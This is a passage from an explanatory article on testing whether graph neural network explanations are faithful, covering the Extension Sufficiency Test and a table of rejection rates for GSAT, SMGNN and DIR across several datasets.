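Azzolin and colleagues tested faithfulness metrics on the planted explanations, which a good metric should reject. They allowed each metric 50 changes per graph. Metrics of sufficiency reject an explanation if changing the rest of the graph changes the prediction, and metrics of necessity reject it if changing the explanation leaves the prediction the same.

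Several metrics rejected almost none of the planted explanations on at least one dataset. Deleting random edges outside the explanation failed on the colored nodes, because deleting edges never changes how many nodes are red or blue. Chen and colleagues' measure also failed there. Deleting everything outside the explanation failed on the movie reviews, and a necessity test, which deletes the explanation itself, failed on the molecules. Necessity tests are unreliable here because deleting a code changes the output of a predictor that relies on it.

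*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that the smallest subgraph that settles the class can score zero on a measure that combines sufficiency and necessity. A molecule with both chlorine and bromine poses the same problem as the earlier review with both "awful" and "dreadful". A penalty that favors small explanations can therefore work against faithfulness even if the selector is honest. This fits the finding in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) that faithfulness metrics aren't interchangeable.

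The metric that Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose is the Extension Sufficiency Test, or EST. It keeps the explanation *R*, deletes any combination of the other nodes and edges, and looks for the largest change in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here *f* is the whole network, including the selector, and *d* measures the difference between two predictions. For the molecule with carbon, oxygen and chlorine, the explanation is the carbon atom. Keeping the carbon and oxygen but deleting the chlorine changes the prediction to "not toxic", so EST rejects the explanation. For the molecule with nitrogen, the explanation is the oxygen atom, which is equally meaningless, but EST accepts it because deleting atoms can't add the chlorine or bromine that would change the prediction.

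Only EST had the highest or nearly the highest rejection rate in every test. In tests where other metrics rejected almost none of the planted explanations, EST rejected roughly half or more. With more attempts per graph, its rate rose to about 65%, while the others leveled off at around 17% or didn't improve. That is enough to detect a bad network over many graphs, but it gives little assurance about a single map.

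EST also sometimes rejects a faithful explanation, since the prediction may change only because the reduced graph is unlike those the network was trained on. Azzolin and colleagues accept some of these false alarms because they consider it worse to pass a misleading explanation.

### Codes that nobody planted

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the networks without planting anything, using settings that favor small explanations. The table gives accuracy and the percentage of explanations that each test rejects.

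| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | EST | Delete all the rest | Delete random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Colored nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Mutagenic molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Mutagenic molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
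| Movie reviews | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Movie reviews | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| Movie reviews | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

Some of these networks had learned a code on their own. SMGNN highlighted green and violet nodes in the artificial graphs and background pixels in the digit images, and DIR highlighted punctuation and common function words in the reviews. But SMGNN highlighted emotional words in the reviews, and GSAT highlighted the pixels of the digits. The same design can therefore select meaningful inputs on one dataset and meaningless ones on another, with good accuracy on both.

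For the molecules, Azzolin and colleagues found that GSAT tended to highlight single atoms that are of little use for identifying the class, and EST rejected 64.5% of its explanations. In Miao and colleagues' earlier test on mutagenic molecules, GSAT ranked the edges of the nitro and amino groups almost perfectly. The settings differed, and some of the rejections may be false alarms caused by unfamiliar molecules, but the earlier result evidently doesn't hold for every way of training GSAT.

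GSAT scored zeros on movie reviews because it selected the entire graph, which left nothing outside the explanation to delete. EST can't detect irrelevant inputs in an explanation that also contains the relevant ones, so a low rejection rate means little unless the explanation is also small.
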